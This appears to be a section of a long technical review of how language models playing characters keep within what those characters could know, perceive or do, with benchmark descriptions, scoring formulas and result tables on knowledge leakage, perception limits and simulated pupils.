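To test the system, the researchers wrote KBF-QA, a set of 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. The character should answer 2,442 of them and decline the other 1,944. Dr Seward, for example, should remember that his escaped patient went to a deserted house, because Seward found him there, but he should decline the question about Lucy's imitation.

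### Why a role must not win by refusing

A model that refuses every question would score perfectly on a test made up only of questions about facts its role could not have learned. KBF-QA also includes questions the role should answer, but accuracy is still misleading. Refusing all 4,386 questions would be correct for 1,944 of them, or 44%, while the best of the six earlier methods in the study gets about 41%.

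The researchers therefore combine the two scores with a weighted harmonic mean:

KBF = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ / recall + n₂ / refusal)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions to answer and to decline. A very low value for either score makes its fraction in the denominator very large, which pulls the result down. When one score is zero, the researchers set the result to zero. The following table adds plain accuracy for comparison, along with a role that always refuses:

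| System | Recall | Refusal | Plain accuracy | KBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary search of the novel | 63.8 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 18.9 |
| Perspective-bounded memory | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| The same without its store of facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 47.3 | 17.8 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 100 | 44.3 | 0 |

The fourth row shows the system without its store of facts. It refused correctly 93% of the time, more often than the complete version, but could recall almost nothing. It would still rank well above an ordinary search of the novel on plain accuracy, but the two have almost the same harmonic mean because each is nearly useless at half the task.

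The gain from perspective-bounded memory is impressive, but the comparison favours it. The lists that control what a character may look up use the same visibility rules that decide which questions the character should decline, so the answer to a forbidden question is missing from the character's memory by design. None of the rival systems had such lists. When the researchers kept the facts but removed the restriction, recall fell to 55.0% and refusal to 49.8%. Accurate lists clearly help, but a developer would first have to produce them. Even without access to the answers, the complete system failed to decline almost a fifth of the forbidden questions, perhaps because the underlying model, gpt-5-mini, had learned the novels in training or guessed.

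*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of measures called MREval, one part of which, "bounding", covers questions beyond the character's knowledge. Each reply gets two scores from 1 to 10. The first is for not revealing a particular forbidden answer, such as a plot spoiler. The second is for responding sensibly, with doubt, a refusal or a reasonable guess instead of a confident invention. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies, and the researchers adjusted its scores to match those of one human rater.

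On the English questions, with an ordinary description of the character, Qwen3-8B scored 8.85 for avoiding the forbidden answer but only 6.63 for responding sensibly. The far smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 8.46 and 6.20. Its high first score probably doesn't show that it can withhold what the character shouldn't know, because a model that has never learned how a novel ends can't reveal the ending, and a wrong guess won't match the forbidden answer. The score for responding sensibly is meant to catch such guesses.

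Wang and colleagues also found that bounding correlated only weakly with other role-playing abilities, such as picking the relevant part of a profile. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which plays a character well in other ways will stay within what the character knows.

### Stating the limit and then crossing it

When a model reveals facts its role could not have learned, it may have failed to recognise the boundary, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. In the second case, called the awareness-compliance gap, the model correctly states the role's limit when asked but crosses it when speaking as the role. *CHARM*, a benchmark by Han and colleagues, measures this gap by asking two questions in separate conversations.

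In one pair of questions, the model plays Shakespeare. The first is a direct yes-or-no question, "Do you know Beth Harmon?", about the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. The second presupposes that he knows her: "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" The options include the true answer, Mr Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage, and "I cannot answer that question", which is the only correct choice for Shakespeare. Other pairs concern modern things, such as smartphones, instead of people and characters.

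The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model recognised the boundary, declined the second question, or fell into the gap. The last two columns split the gap by subject:

| Model | Recognised | Declined | Gap | Gap: named people and characters | Gap: modern things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 72.1 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 50.3 | 87.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 33.6 | 55.6 | 6.8 |
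| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 52.0 | 60.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 37.4 | 53.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 18.2 |

For every model, the gap between recognising the boundary and respecting it accounts for more failures than not recognising it. Qwen3-8B has the smallest gap, partly because it recognised the boundary least often and so had fewer chances to ignore it. The newer commercial models now almost never play a Shakespeare who knows about smartphones, but GPT-5.5 answers questions about Beth Harmon even more readily than GPT-4o did.

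Han and colleagues suggest that facts about a particular person are harder for a model to withhold than general modern concepts. The wording of the question may also matter. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is addressed to Shakespeare, so it is obviously absurd. "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" reads like a quiz question, with no cue that Shakespeare is supposed to be answering.

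To check whether the models really had the knowledge, the researchers then had them play Beth Harmon herself and answer the same questions. When GPT-5.5 had recognised the boundary and still picked the true answer, it also answered correctly as Beth in 98% of cases. For Gemini the figure was 100%, so both models were clearly leaking knowledge. GPT-4o picked the true answer only 60 times in more than 500 gap cases about named people and characters. It usually chose a false one, so its Shakespeare was mostly making things up. However, some false options differ from the truth by only a word or two, and choosing one of those can still reveal a good deal.

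The gap also varied by culture, averaging more than 50% for Spanish characters but less than 40% for Korean and Indonesian ones. Han and colleagues think facts about better-documented people may be harder for models to suppress, although the results varied a lot from model to model.

*CHARM* probably overstates how often models leak in conversation. GPT-4o scored almost perfectly when Liu and colleagues asked Gandalf about Harry Potter and let him reply freely, but in *CHARM* it declined only 10% of the questions about named people and characters. The instructions in *CHARM* may explain part of the difference, because they ask for both the correct answer and the one the character would most likely give, and for Shakespeare these are different options. The benchmark's main score also includes no questions that the role should answer, so a model that always said no to the first question and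 always declined the second would get full marks, a weakness that KBF-QA avoids.

The gap nearly closed when Han and colleagues put the two questions in one conversation. After GPT-4o had said that Shakespeare didn't know Beth Harmon, it declined 81% of the follow-up questions about such people and characters, up from 10%. The researchers caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with its earlier denial. That explanation fits the *TimeChara* result less well, because GPT-4o's leaks fell sharply there even though the warning about future events came from a separate step and the character hadn't denied anything yet.

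## Perception limits: facts in the prompt that the role could not see or hear

Games and simulations usually keep a record of each scene, including who is in the room, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. When a character speaks, the software passes this record to a language model, which replies as that character, so the prompt contains things the character missed. If a model playing Shakespeare uses a fact about Beth Harmon, that fact comes from its training. Here the forbidden fact is in the prompt, next to a note that the character didn't perceive it, so the model doesn't need prior knowledge of a novel to identify what the character shouldn't know.

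### Mira and the glove

Zhang wrote 480 scenes of this kind. In one, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented seaside district. In the scene's only event, Alex says in English that the glove is in the church, and a true-or-false flag marks the remark as inaudible to Mira. A companion then asks Mira what she has learned about the item and its location. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, replied as Mira, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church." Given the same scene in a separate conversation, the model correctly answered that Mira had not heard the remark.

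One such reply could be a lucky guess, so every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says the broom is in the stairwell. Qwen3.5-9B's reply changed to mention the broom and the stairwell, so the model must have been using Alex's remark.

The score for each reply compares the two facts:

net use = I(target) − I(foil)

The target is the fact hidden in the version the reply answers, and the foil is the fact from the twin version. I is 1 if the reply names the object or the place, and 0 otherwise. Zhang averages the result over both versions and reports it in percentage points.

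Suppose a model repeats the hidden remark in 60% of its replies and otherwise guesses, always suggesting the church:

| Version | Names the target | Names the foil | Net use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glove is in the church | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| The broom is in the stairwell | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Average | 80% | 20% | 60 |

Counting only correct answers would give 80%, because half of the guesses are right. Subtracting the foil answers gives 60%, which is how often the model used the remark. A model that always guessed the church would score 100 in one version and −100 in the other, for an average of zero. The method works only on averages, so it can't show whether any particular mention of the church was a guess.

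A character who never said anything would also score zero, so Zhang adds scenes in which Mira can hear Alex and reports how often her replies use the fact. This rate, called permitted use, should be close to 100%.

A program scores each reply by searching it for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. Two people who saw neither the program's labels nor the models' names agreed with it on 773 of the 782 replies they could classify.

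### Reading the boundary and crossing it

The first group of scenes uses three characters from a role-playing game. Someone speaks near one of them, either in English that the character can't hear or in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which the character doesn't know. Zhang ran these scenes on 11 open-weight models with at most 40 billion parameters.

Net use was 67 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech it couldn't hear. No model scored below 45 on either. Google's Gemma-4-31B, asked about a remark its character couldn't hear, replied, "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer." When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, only 0.3% of replies named the target.

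The companion's question explains only part of this. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the people had said, but still 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

When Zhang asked the models, out of character, whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. On the scenes they got right, net use was still 68 points, about the same as overall. This is the awareness-compliance gap that *CHARM* measures for facts from training. One reply shows both the awareness and the failure to comply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

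One exception was GLM-4.7-Flash, which answered in all 288 scenes that the character understood the foreign speech, so its leaks there came from misreading the scene. Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread the flag for inaudible speech. A model could pass this check by always denying that the character perceived anything. To rule this out, Zhang asked four models about events the character could perceive. They nearly always answered correctly, except that Nemotron-3-Nano denied that the character saw about a quarter of the visible actions.

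Stating the boundary more plainly helped. In the main language test, the scene listed only the languages the character spoke, so the model had to infer that the character didn't understand the speech. Adding a flag for this lowered net use by 22 points, and stating it in a full sentence lowered it by 33. Even with the sentence, net use stayed between 39 and 69 points for six of the 11 models.

The headline figures of 67 and 72 don't show which boundary is harder to keep, because only the hearing test had a direct flag. When Zhang used matching flags and descriptions in both tests, unheard speech leaked 27 points more than foreign speech. This may be because Spanish text in the prompt is itself a cue to the language barrier, while nothing in the wording of an English line marks it as inaudible.

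### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

Mira's scene belongs to a second, simpler group, in which each scene has one event and a short description of the character. Zhang used this group to test two more ways a character can miss something. In some scenes, Alex puts an object away where the character can't see it. In others, Alex sends someone else a private message.

With invented characters, whom no model could have read about, net use across the 11 models was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for speech in a language the character didn't know, 61 for hidden actions and 72 for private messages. Mistral-Small-24B almost never used speech its character couldn't understand, but it repeated unheard speech and private messages in most replies.

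The hidden fact also influenced what characters did. Zhang had four of the models choose between two places to search, then changed the hidden fact so that the object was in the other place. The change made them 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to choose the object's new location, depending on the type of scene. In a stealth game, a guard with this flaw could walk straight to the player's hiding place without mentioning it.

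Leaks didn't fade over time, either. After four unrelated exchanges, net use had hardly changed for three of the four kinds of scene and had risen from 43 to 58 points for foreign speech.

### When the layout decides

Zhang also tested six proprietary models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an example of a large open-weight model. The first two columns of results show net use in the game scenes. The last two are explained below.

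| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Plain format | Game format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

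Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, and they still used the facts about 99% of the time when permitted. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose net use was 26 points. Stating explicitly in the prompt that the character didn't understand the speech raised its net use to 36 points, although the same flag had helped the open-weight models. A high reasoning setting lowered its net use from 26 points to 3.

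The other two columns come from an experiment on prompt format. Gemma-4-31B had leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the game scenes but only 4 in the plain ones, although a flag marked the speech as inaudible in both. To find out why, Zhang started with the plain prompts and replaced one feature at a time with its equivalent from the game scenes: the system prompt, the character description, the layout of the scene data or the companion's question.

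Changing only the layout raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 points on 96 new scenes. This had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, but giving that model the game's character description raised its score from 9 to 68 points. For two other models, the wording of the question had the largest effect. The table's last column shows the result of replacing all four features at once, which also raised the average score of the 11 smaller models from 64 to 97 points.

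These models changed how they treated speech the character couldn't hear. They had not simply become more talkative, because they were already repeating what the character could hear, with permitted use of at least 80% in every format.

In the reverse experiment, Zhang simplified the game prompts by using the plain scenes' question and a minimal context, but Gemma-4-31B still leaked at about 50 points. Testing a model in one format therefore tells a developer little about how it will behave in another, including for the proprietary models that scored near zero. Zhang tested those models only with the question about what was said, and tried changing single features on only two of them.

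### Does the model write as the story's author?

Zhang suggests the leaks come from the models' training text. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters fail to notice. A model given a whole scene may therefore continue it as a story told by a narrator who sees everything.

If so, a model asked to write the character's line as the scene's author should leak about as much as one asked to be the character. Zhang found that it did. For speech the character couldn't understand, the models leaked 76 points as authors and 82 when role-playing with the same question. For speech the character couldn't hear, they leaked 81 as authors and 87 when role-playing.

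This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A model that used whatever in the prompt seemed to answer the question would produce similar numbers. A competent novelist also wouldn't let Mira repeat something she couldn't hear, so writing as an author doesn't by itself explain the mistake. The proprietary models were presumably trained on much the same fiction, so later training can evidently overcome the habit.

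*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of simulating a conversation. In one, a single model knew both characters' private goals and secrets and wrote the whole dialogue. In the other, two models each played one character and saw only that character's information. The single model's characters achieved more of their goals, and human raters found their dialogue more natural. When haggling over a price, they always reached a deal, while the separately played characters tended to walk away if agreement looked unlikely.

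Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on dialogues written by a single model, but this helped it only a little when it had to play one character with private information. Developers often use such dialogues as training data. Some of the characters in them may act on things they couldn't know, and a model trained on those dialogues would then learn the habit that Zhang describes.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

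Zhang calls the failure a curse of knowledge, a term from psychology. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom had people read about Vicki, who leaves her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. People who knew that the violin was in the red container gave a 34% chance that Vicki would look there first, compared with 23% for people who knew only that her sister had moved it.

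The human effect is probably smaller than that. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven larger experiments and estimated it at less than half the original size. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an online replication atlas, lists one other replication attempt, which failed. The comparison with models is also loose, because the people in these experiments slightly misjudged what Vicki would do, whereas most of Zhang's models correctly identified what the character knew but did not use it in their role-played responses.

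Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, are a closer parallel. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories about people who are unaware of something. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

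| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o almost always recognised that the person didn't know, but then usually faulted the person for acting on that ignorance. It judged Mary by the state of the crisps rather than by what she knew about them. Its scores on these judgements were far below the 50% expected from guessing.

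The models in this test answer questions about Mary from outside the story, so role-playing can't be the cause of their mistakes. Giving GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a role, such as a lawyer or a psychologist, didn't close the gap. Role-playing may still make the problem worse.

Reminding GPT-4o of its own answer about awareness raised its behaviour score from 49.5% to 82.8%, though its judgement score reached only 42.2%. A system prompt telling it to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference. Asking it to think step by step helped less than the reminder, because its reasoning could overlook what a character didn't know. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away from the snake, even though the neighbour didn't know it was there.

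In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for the step at which this reasoning fails. The eight models they tested were generally good at working out who had seen or heard each event. But the models still struggled with false beliefs when given a correct list of who had perceived what, because they had trouble setting aside the events the person had missed.

It is unclear how much of this ability models already have. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that a reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on *SimpleToM*'s questions about what a character will do from 28.9% to 63.2%, so the model could do much better than it normally did. Showing it an answered question from a similar story worked about as well on these questions (66.0%), but lowered its score on judging the character's behaviour from 26.2%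 to 14.0%. A prompt that helps a model predict behaviour can therefore make it worse at judging that behaviour.

### Telling the model less

A developer can tell the model to respect the character's perception limits, have it work out the character's point of view first, or leave the hidden facts out of the prompt. Zhang compared these approaches on six open-weight models and 48 plain scenes. The table's middle four columns give net use, and the last gives average permitted use.

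| Method | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene with a flag | 57 | 31 | 46 | 57 | 89% |
| Flag plus a written rule | 34 | 32 | 27 | 31 | 96% |
| Self-filtering | 48 | 2 | 22 | 5 | 73% |
| Software removes the event | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% |
| Character view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% |

The written rule reduced most kinds of leaks without making the characters less informative, but it did not reduce leaks from foreign speech. In the game scenes, a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points and permitted use by 9.

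In self-filtering, the model reduces the scene to what the character can perceive before it replies. This nearly stopped two kinds of leak, but it also removed information the character was allowed to know. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese. In those scenes, its use of information the character was allowed to know fell from 86% to zero.

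A gentler version asks the model to list what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from that list. The idea goes back to *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which had models pick out the events a person knew about before answering questions about that person. In the game scenes, Zhang's version cut net use by 65% on average and lowered permitted use by only 2 points.

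The result depends on whether the list leaves out the hidden facts. Gemma-4-31B and three other models left them out and then revealed almost none of them, while GLM-4.7-Flash included them in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. Wilf and colleagues had found the same weakness. Accuracy on false beliefs was 81% on one test and 71% on another when GPT-3.5 selected the events, and 96% on both when people selected them.

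Letting the open-weight models think before replying did not reliably reduce leaks. On average, leaks of foreign speech did not change, and leaks of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 points to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash's leaks of foreign speech rose from 63 points to 89. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that the character didn't understand the language, but its reply still had him reveal where the wallet was.

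The last two methods in the table don't rely on the model to ignore hidden facts, because the game's software controls what the model receives. Removing the event stops the leak, but the character may miss something anyone would have noticed. The character view replaces a hidden event with the part that remains observable, such as "Alex appears to put something away." In a larger comparison on four models, characters mentioned this observable part in every reply with the character view, but in only 32% of replies when the software removed the event. The view also stopped hidden facts from influencing where characters searched.

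Perspective-bounded memory applies the same principle to novels, and developers also use the principle to protect private data. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a system that limits the data a conversational agent receives so that the agent can't disclose the rest.

Withholding the fact also prevents the model from hinting at it, which net use can't measure because it counts only named objects and places. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but the stories often gave it away. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Given a secret word and two stories written with different secrets, the same model picked the right story 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.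 Telling models to avoid every association with the word didn't solve the problem, because most then wrote so conspicuously about other things that the avoidance was a clue.

Holtzman and West found no such leakage in short jokes, and Zhang's characters speak only a line or two, so hints may be rare in these scenes. Hints could matter more in a long game, where a player might become suspicious of a character who never mentions the church. Researchers could test for hints with Zhang's twins by showing a second model one of Mira's replies and asking which of the two facts she had been near.

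The character view also needs an accurate record of what each character perceived. Zhang's scenes are short and contain a single hidden fact, so the record is always complete. In a longer game, Mira might hear only half of a sentence, or a friend might tell her about the glove an hour later. If the software doesn't record that conversation, she will keep denying that she knows about the glove.

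## Ability limits: playing someone less capable

A game developer can keep a remark from Mira by leaving it out of the prompt, but can't remove the model's ability to subtract that way. A model playing Raphael, a simulated third-grader, has to get 325 − 74 wrong. Raphael subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so 5 − 4 gives 1, 7 − 2 gives 5, and the 3 comes down unchanged. He answers 351 instead of 251.

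In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) searched a set of simulations, in which teachers practise drawing out a pupil's thinking, for replies that broke the pupils' profiles. One of the simulated pupils, Raphael, knows his subtraction facts up to 20 and can name the ones, tens and hundreds places, but he can't borrow from the next column and doesn't notice that anything is wrong.

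A model playing someone who can't do a task should often try it and fail instead of saying "I don't know", which can suit a character who lacks a fact. When a teacher asked a model playing Raphael to take 70 from 120, it replied "I don't know", and Xu and colleagues count this as an error. Raphael's method gives 150, so the model should have given that answer. A teacher can work out from 150 what Raphael is doing, but can learn very little from "I don't know". According to his profile, Raphael should refuse when the second number is larger than the first, because he can see that he can't do those problems.

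Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a believable pupil. The pupil should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant. The mistakes should follow from the pupil's stated limits and persist when the question is reworded. Everywhere else, the pupil should perform at the assigned level, without expert shortcuts or random errors. Raphael should therefore say that 325 − 30 is 315 however the teacher phrases the question, and still get 18 − 9 right immediately.

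### The right number of mistakes

Test designers use item response theory to describe how often a pupil should be wrong. Its simplest version gives each pupil an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, exp(0) is 1 and the pupil has a 50% chance. Suppose a pupil of ability 0 and a language model of ability 4 answer the same three questions. For the hardest, the pupil's chance is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or 1 / 8.39:

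| Difficulty of the question | Pupil (θ = 0) | Model (θ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 99% |
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% |

To play this pupil, the model has to miss the hardest question about seven times in eight and the easiest about a quarter of the time, so it would also be wrong to solve every easy question and fail every hard one.

The formula doesn't predict which wrong answer the pupil gives or account for lucky guesses. It also assumes that every question separates strong pupils from weak ones equally sharply. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) treats this sharpness, called discrimination, as a separate property that is harder to infer from a question's text.

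Models told to play a pupil usually get scores far from those of real pupils. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had six models take a reading test as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader and reminded them in the prompt that the pupil might not always be right. The 1,198 real pupils averaged 0.687, while the models averaged between 0.956 and 0.985. Writing the prompt in Norwegian didn't bring the models down to a child's level.

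The models also lacked the pupils' variety. On a measure of how much two sets of scores differ, where 0 means identical, a second group of real pupils was 0.006 from the first group, while the models were 0.634 to 0.773 from it. Random guessing averaged only 0.378 on the test, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was, at a distance of 0.518.

Role-played pupils can also be too weak. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-397B answer questions as real students whose answers were on record. In a Brazilian science exam, the students averaged 0.39 and their simulated versions about 0.82. In Chinese third-grade mathematics, the students averaged 0.83 and their simulated versions about 0.50. Describing each student to the model hardly helped. In Brazil, the weakest third of the students answered 22% of the questions correctly and the strongest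 third 61%, but the model scored 78% when playing the weakest and 82% when playing the strongest.

An earlier experiment gave a more hopeful result. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations. In one task, a boy's mother moves his chocolate while he is out, and the simulated child has to say where the boy will look for it. Both models answered correctly more often as the simulated child got older, but GPT-4 was too accurate in some conditions, notably when the prompt contained samples of real children's speech.

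This shows that a model can adjust in the right direction, which is easier than getting the rate right. The models may also have been drawing on child psychology textbooks, which describe when children start to pass this test but not the age at which a child can answer a particular question about a Norwegian reading passage. On medical exams, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports from earlier studies that models told to play weak, average and strong candidates didn't consistently perform in that order, and that highly capable models had particular difficulty performing below their ability.

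### Taking the text away

Balog and Bakken got much closer to real scores by limiting what the model could remember. The model first reads the passage and writes down at most four facts from it. The software then removes the passage, and the model has to answer every question from those facts. The limit of four comes from research on working memory, which suggests that adults can hold about four items at once and children no more. In a second version, which imitates a pupil scanning for an answer, the model sees the question first and keeps two relevant facts.

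The table gives the results for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, which came closest to the pupils' average. The last column shows the correlation between how hard each question was for the simulated pupils and how hard it was for real ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Method | Gap from the pupils' average | Match on difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | 0.285 | 0.290 |
| Two facts, chosen for the question | 0.238 | 0.454 |
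| Four facts, chosen beforehand | 0.031 | 0.304 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| A second group of real pupils | 0.026 | 0.895 |

With four facts, the model's average score was almost as close to the pupils' average as another group of children's was. But the model mostly failed on different questions from the pupils, and it matched which questions they found hard less well than random guessing did. Guessing probably does this well because of the question formats. A guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question but rarely when the pupil has to tick every correct box, and the box-ticking questions were also the hardest for the children.

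The improvement came from the limit itself, since four random facts worked about as well as four the model selected as important. Simpler ways of lowering the score failed. One of the two models told to play a below-average pupil largely did not follow the instruction. Randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones produced the right average score, but the simulated difficulties then had almost no relation to the real ones.

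The method turns an ability limit into a knowledge boundary. The model still picks out accurate facts and reasons about them like a capable adult, but it fails because the answer is no longer there. The method can't imitate a ten-year-old who has the whole page in front of her and misunderstands it. It also wouldn't help with Raphael, whose problem contains only two numbers.

### Leaks in the middle of a lesson

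Xu and colleagues studied 130 transcripts of teachers talking to Raphael and two other simulated pupils, with 3,339 pupil replies. They call replies that go beyond the pupil's profile "competence leakage" and distinguish two kinds. In knowledge leakage, the pupil solves something he shouldn't be able to solve, as when Raphael correctly says that taking 30 apples from 325 leaves 295. In metacognition leakage, the pupil notices or corrects a misconception he shouldn't be aware of. For example, Raphael should say he is doing it right when offered a hint, but in one lesson he explained exactly what was wrong with his method.

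| Lesson | Violations | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, Grade 1 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction, Grade 3 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Mystery substance, Grade 5 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The researchers selected only transcripts in which human annotators had found at least one violation, so the figures show what kinds of violation occur but not how often simulated pupils leak. In the addition lessons, leaks made up less than half of the violations. In the rest, the pupil fell short of his profile or broke it in some other way. The researchers also didn't control what the teachers asked, so metacognition leakage may be rarer only because teachers asked fewer questions that could prompt it.

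They then replayed past leaks from the subtraction and science lessons to see whether the leaks would happen again. Each replay ended with the teacher's question that had set off the leak, and the researchers varied what came before it. The model received the question alone, the earlier conversation as text in the system prompt, or the same conversation as ordinary turns. In the fourth version, the model wrote the pupil's side of the conversation afresh, and another model adjusted the teacher's lines to fit. These are the results for GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had produced the original leaks:

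| What came before the question | Subtraction | Mystery substance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Original conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Original conversation as turns | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| New conversation by the same model | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Part of this rise comes from how the researchers chose the cases. GPT-5.3-chat had already leaked after these conversations, so restoring them was likely to make it leak again. The last row is better evidence because the model wrote its own replies, and it shows a smaller increase. Other models showed a similar pattern, with the lowest rates on the question alone in four of the five configurations. The grading is also imprecise. When people checked about 200 replies on which at least three of the four LLM judges agreed, they agreed with the judges 81% of the time.

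More reasoning didn't fix the problem. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less than it did without reasoning when given only the question, but slightly more when the question followed a conversation. Zhang similarly found that reasoning didn't reliably stop open-weight models from using facts their characters couldn't perceive.

More capable models generally repeated fewer of the leaks, but in the Norwegian test the stronger models tended to be less realistic. The prompts probably explain the difference. Raphael's profile spells out his method, so a model that follows instructions well can carry it out. With the prompt "Answer as a typical fifth-grader", the model has to invent the mistakes, and a stronger model makes fewer of its own.

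### Whether a misconception survives teaching

Raphael's profile includes a rule against learning. If a teacher explains borrowing, he may follow her directions for one problem, but he has to return to his own method on the next. This rule works for an exercise where teachers try to find out how a pupil thinks. But to practice explaining, a teacher needs a pupil who improves when the explanation is right and stays confused when it isn't.

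Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested models for this quality, which they call misconception faithfulness. The model plays a pupil who has given a wrong answer, for example that 182 − 125 is 63, from the same habit that Raphael has. It then receives one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addresses the pupil's actual misconception, in this case the failure to borrow. Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception from the same area of mathematics. Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong. The score compares how often the pupil switches to the correct answer after each kind:

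selective flip score = F(targeted) − ½ · [ F(misaligned) + F(generic) ]

On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B switched after 91% of targeted, 89% of misaligned and 73% of generic feedback. Its score is 0.91 − ½ · (0.89 + 0.73), or 0.10. For GPT-OSS-120B the three rates were 96%, 94% and 93%, which gives 0.02. All seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.14, even when the prompt encouraged them to consider whether the feedback was relevant. Any sign that the answer was wrong led them to solve the problem properly.

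The test is somewhat unfair because the prompt gave the model the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. A model that hasn't identified why the pupil wrote 63 can't determine which feedback should help. But Do and colleagues also had the models explain the pupil's reasoning before receiving any feedback. Several stronger models gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, then abandoned it just as readily.

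Practising on a pupil like this could make someone a worse teacher. Yuan and colleagues warn that if a simulated pupil masters a concept after one simple hint, novice teachers will learn to rely on simple hints. With the models above, teachers could even give a wrong explanation and see it succeed.

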